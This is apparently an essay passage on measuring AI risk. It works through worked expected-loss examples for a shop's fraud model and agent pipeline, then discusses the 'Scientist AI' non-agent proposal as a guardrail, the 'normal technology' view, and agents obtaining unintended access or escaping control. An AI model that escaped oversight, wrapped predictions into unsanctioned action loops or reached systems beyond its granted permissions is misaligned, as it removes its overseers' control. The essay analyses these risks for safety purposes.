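The expected loss from a system over a year is roughly:

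L = N × p × (1 − c) × S

N is the number of cases, p is the share of those cases in which the system makes a harmful error, c is the share of those errors that people catch in time, and S is the average harm from an uncaught error.

Suppose the shop's fraud model automatically closes the accounts of customers it scores as high-risk. It handles 100,000 cases a year and is wrong in 0.2% of them. Customers get 10% of the wrong closures reversed in time to prevent any harm, and each of the rest costs £150 in lost custom and compensation. The expected annual loss is 100,000 × 0.002 × 0.9 × £150 = £27,000.

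The shop also has a pipeline of four agents that can read the same 100,000 cases but can't change anything. It writes reports for staff and makes a serious mistake in 5% of them. Staff catch 80% of the mistakes, and each one they miss wastes £2 of their time. The expected loss is 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × £2 = £2,000.

All these figures are invented. They show that a predictive model can be 13.5 times as risky as a pipeline that makes 25 times as many errors. The table also shows what happens if the two systems swap jobs but keep their own error rates.

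| | Writes reports for staff | Closes accounts automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | £80 | £27,000 |
| Pipeline of four agents | £2,000 | £675,000 |

In either column, the pipeline is 25 times as risky as the predictive model. In either row, closing accounts is about 340 times as risky as writing reports. Comparing systems within a column isolates the effect of design. The two systems the shop actually has also differ in authority and review, and between those two, the predictive model is riskier.

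The 25-fold gap comes entirely from the error rates. If a good checker cut the pipeline's error rate to 0.1%, the pipeline would be half as risky as the predictive model in both jobs. Finding out which error rates are realistic requires testing.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To isolate the effect of a stage, a company would have to hold constant the job, model, authority, attacks, definition of harm, human review and number of cases.

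This is hardest for the step from a generative model to an agent. The shop could let both the chatbot and the agent decide refunds and have staff carry out the decisions, but the agent would lose the payment tool that made it useful. If the agent keeps the tool, it has more authority than the chatbot, and any rise in risk may come from that extra authority.

Insurers face a different problem because they may know little about each system's permissions. Suppose 10% of companies' predictive models and 60% of their agents can move money. Suppose also that the expected loss is £10,000 a year for any system that can move money and £500 for any that can't. The average expected loss is then £1,450 a year for predictive models and £6,200 for agents.

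In this example, an agent and a predictive model with the same permissions are equally risky, so a shop that knows its system's permissions can ignore the stage. An insurer that knows only the stage should still charge more than four times as much for an agent as for a predictive model. Abuadbba and colleagues' marginal risk curve doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

Chan and colleagues' point about authority applies here. If shops give agents payment tools because agents can use them, then moving to an agent tends to raise a shop's risk through the payment tool. The owner can still prevent much of the increase by withholding the tool or setting a low limit.

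### A system that only predicts

Calculating expected loss requires a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for the worst outcomes. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents more capable than people could escape human control, possibly with fatal results for humanity. Because the harm would be extreme and its likelihood is unknown, they appeal to the precautionary principle, which recommends avoiding experiments that might end in catastrophe. They therefore propose developing a powerful system that isn't an agent.

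The proposed system, called a "Scientist AI", would have two parts. A world model would produce theories that explain the available data, and a second part would use those theories to work out how probable each answer to a question is. Both parts would keep track of uncertainty. For example, the system might estimate an 80% chance that a batch of kettles cracked because of faulty glass and a 20% chance that the courier dropped them. Training would reward the system for accurate explanations rather than for completing tasks.

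Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the system for research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail for agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. At the shop, it would be another checker with the power to block.

One objection is that a predictor becomes an agent once somebody puts it in a loop. In 2023, Chan and colleagues pointed to programs such as AutoGPT that already used next-token predictors to carry out multi-step tasks. A user could ask a Scientist AI which message would most likely make a customer drop her complaint, send it, report the result and ask again.

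Bengio and colleagues respond with several restrictions on the system's design. They would keep the training objective independent of what the system's answers do in the world, so the system would gain nothing in training by influencing events. They would also rule out persistent recurrence, whether inside the system or through its surroundings, so that it couldn't build up a plan by feeding its outputs back to itself. Another copy of the system could withhold any answer that might influence events in an unethical way.

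They can also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect. This would stop it from favouring self-fulfilling forecasts, but its predictions could be wrong about the real world. In the earlier bank example, the forecast would stay at 70%, which is too low once the bank raises interest rates in response.

These measures reasonably address the worry that an agent might develop inside the predictor unintentionally. They are less effective against a user who deliberately builds a loop around the predictor, because that user's software keeps the record and carries out the actions. Whoever runs the Scientist AI would have to control who could query it and what they could connect it to. Bengio and colleagues accept that people may build powerful agents despite the risks, which is partly why they offer the system as a guardrail.

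The Scientist AI proposal is a research plan, and its central claim, that the system would become safer with more computing power, is untested. The reasoning is that its training problem has a single best solution, and more computing should bring the system closer to it. If this is right, a very capable predictor could be much less dangerous than a less capable agent, provided that people don't run it in a loop that turns its predictions into actions.

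### The power people grant

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" technologies even though both transformed societies. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They mean "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

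On this view, risk depends largely on the power people give a system, such as the size of a refund agent's limit. People can set such limits at several points before a model affects many lives. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products companies build on it and from the gradual spread of those products. He stresses that the gap between models and products is big, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

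*ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, since AI's impact might arrive slowly at first and still turn out to be unlike anything before it. This is a good objection to the prediction, because a technology's early years are limited evidence about its later ones. It matters less to the point about power, because a refund limit restricts a payment tool in the same way whether AI spreads through the economy in five years or fifty.

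A more serious difficulty is that agents sometimes obtain power nobody meant to give them, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach can cover some of these cases, such as Anthropic's misconfigured security tests, in which people had given the Claude models internet access by mistake. But limits on permissions don't cover an agent that breaks in through an unknown weakness, so the more capable the model, the more its owner needs to test separately what it can reach.
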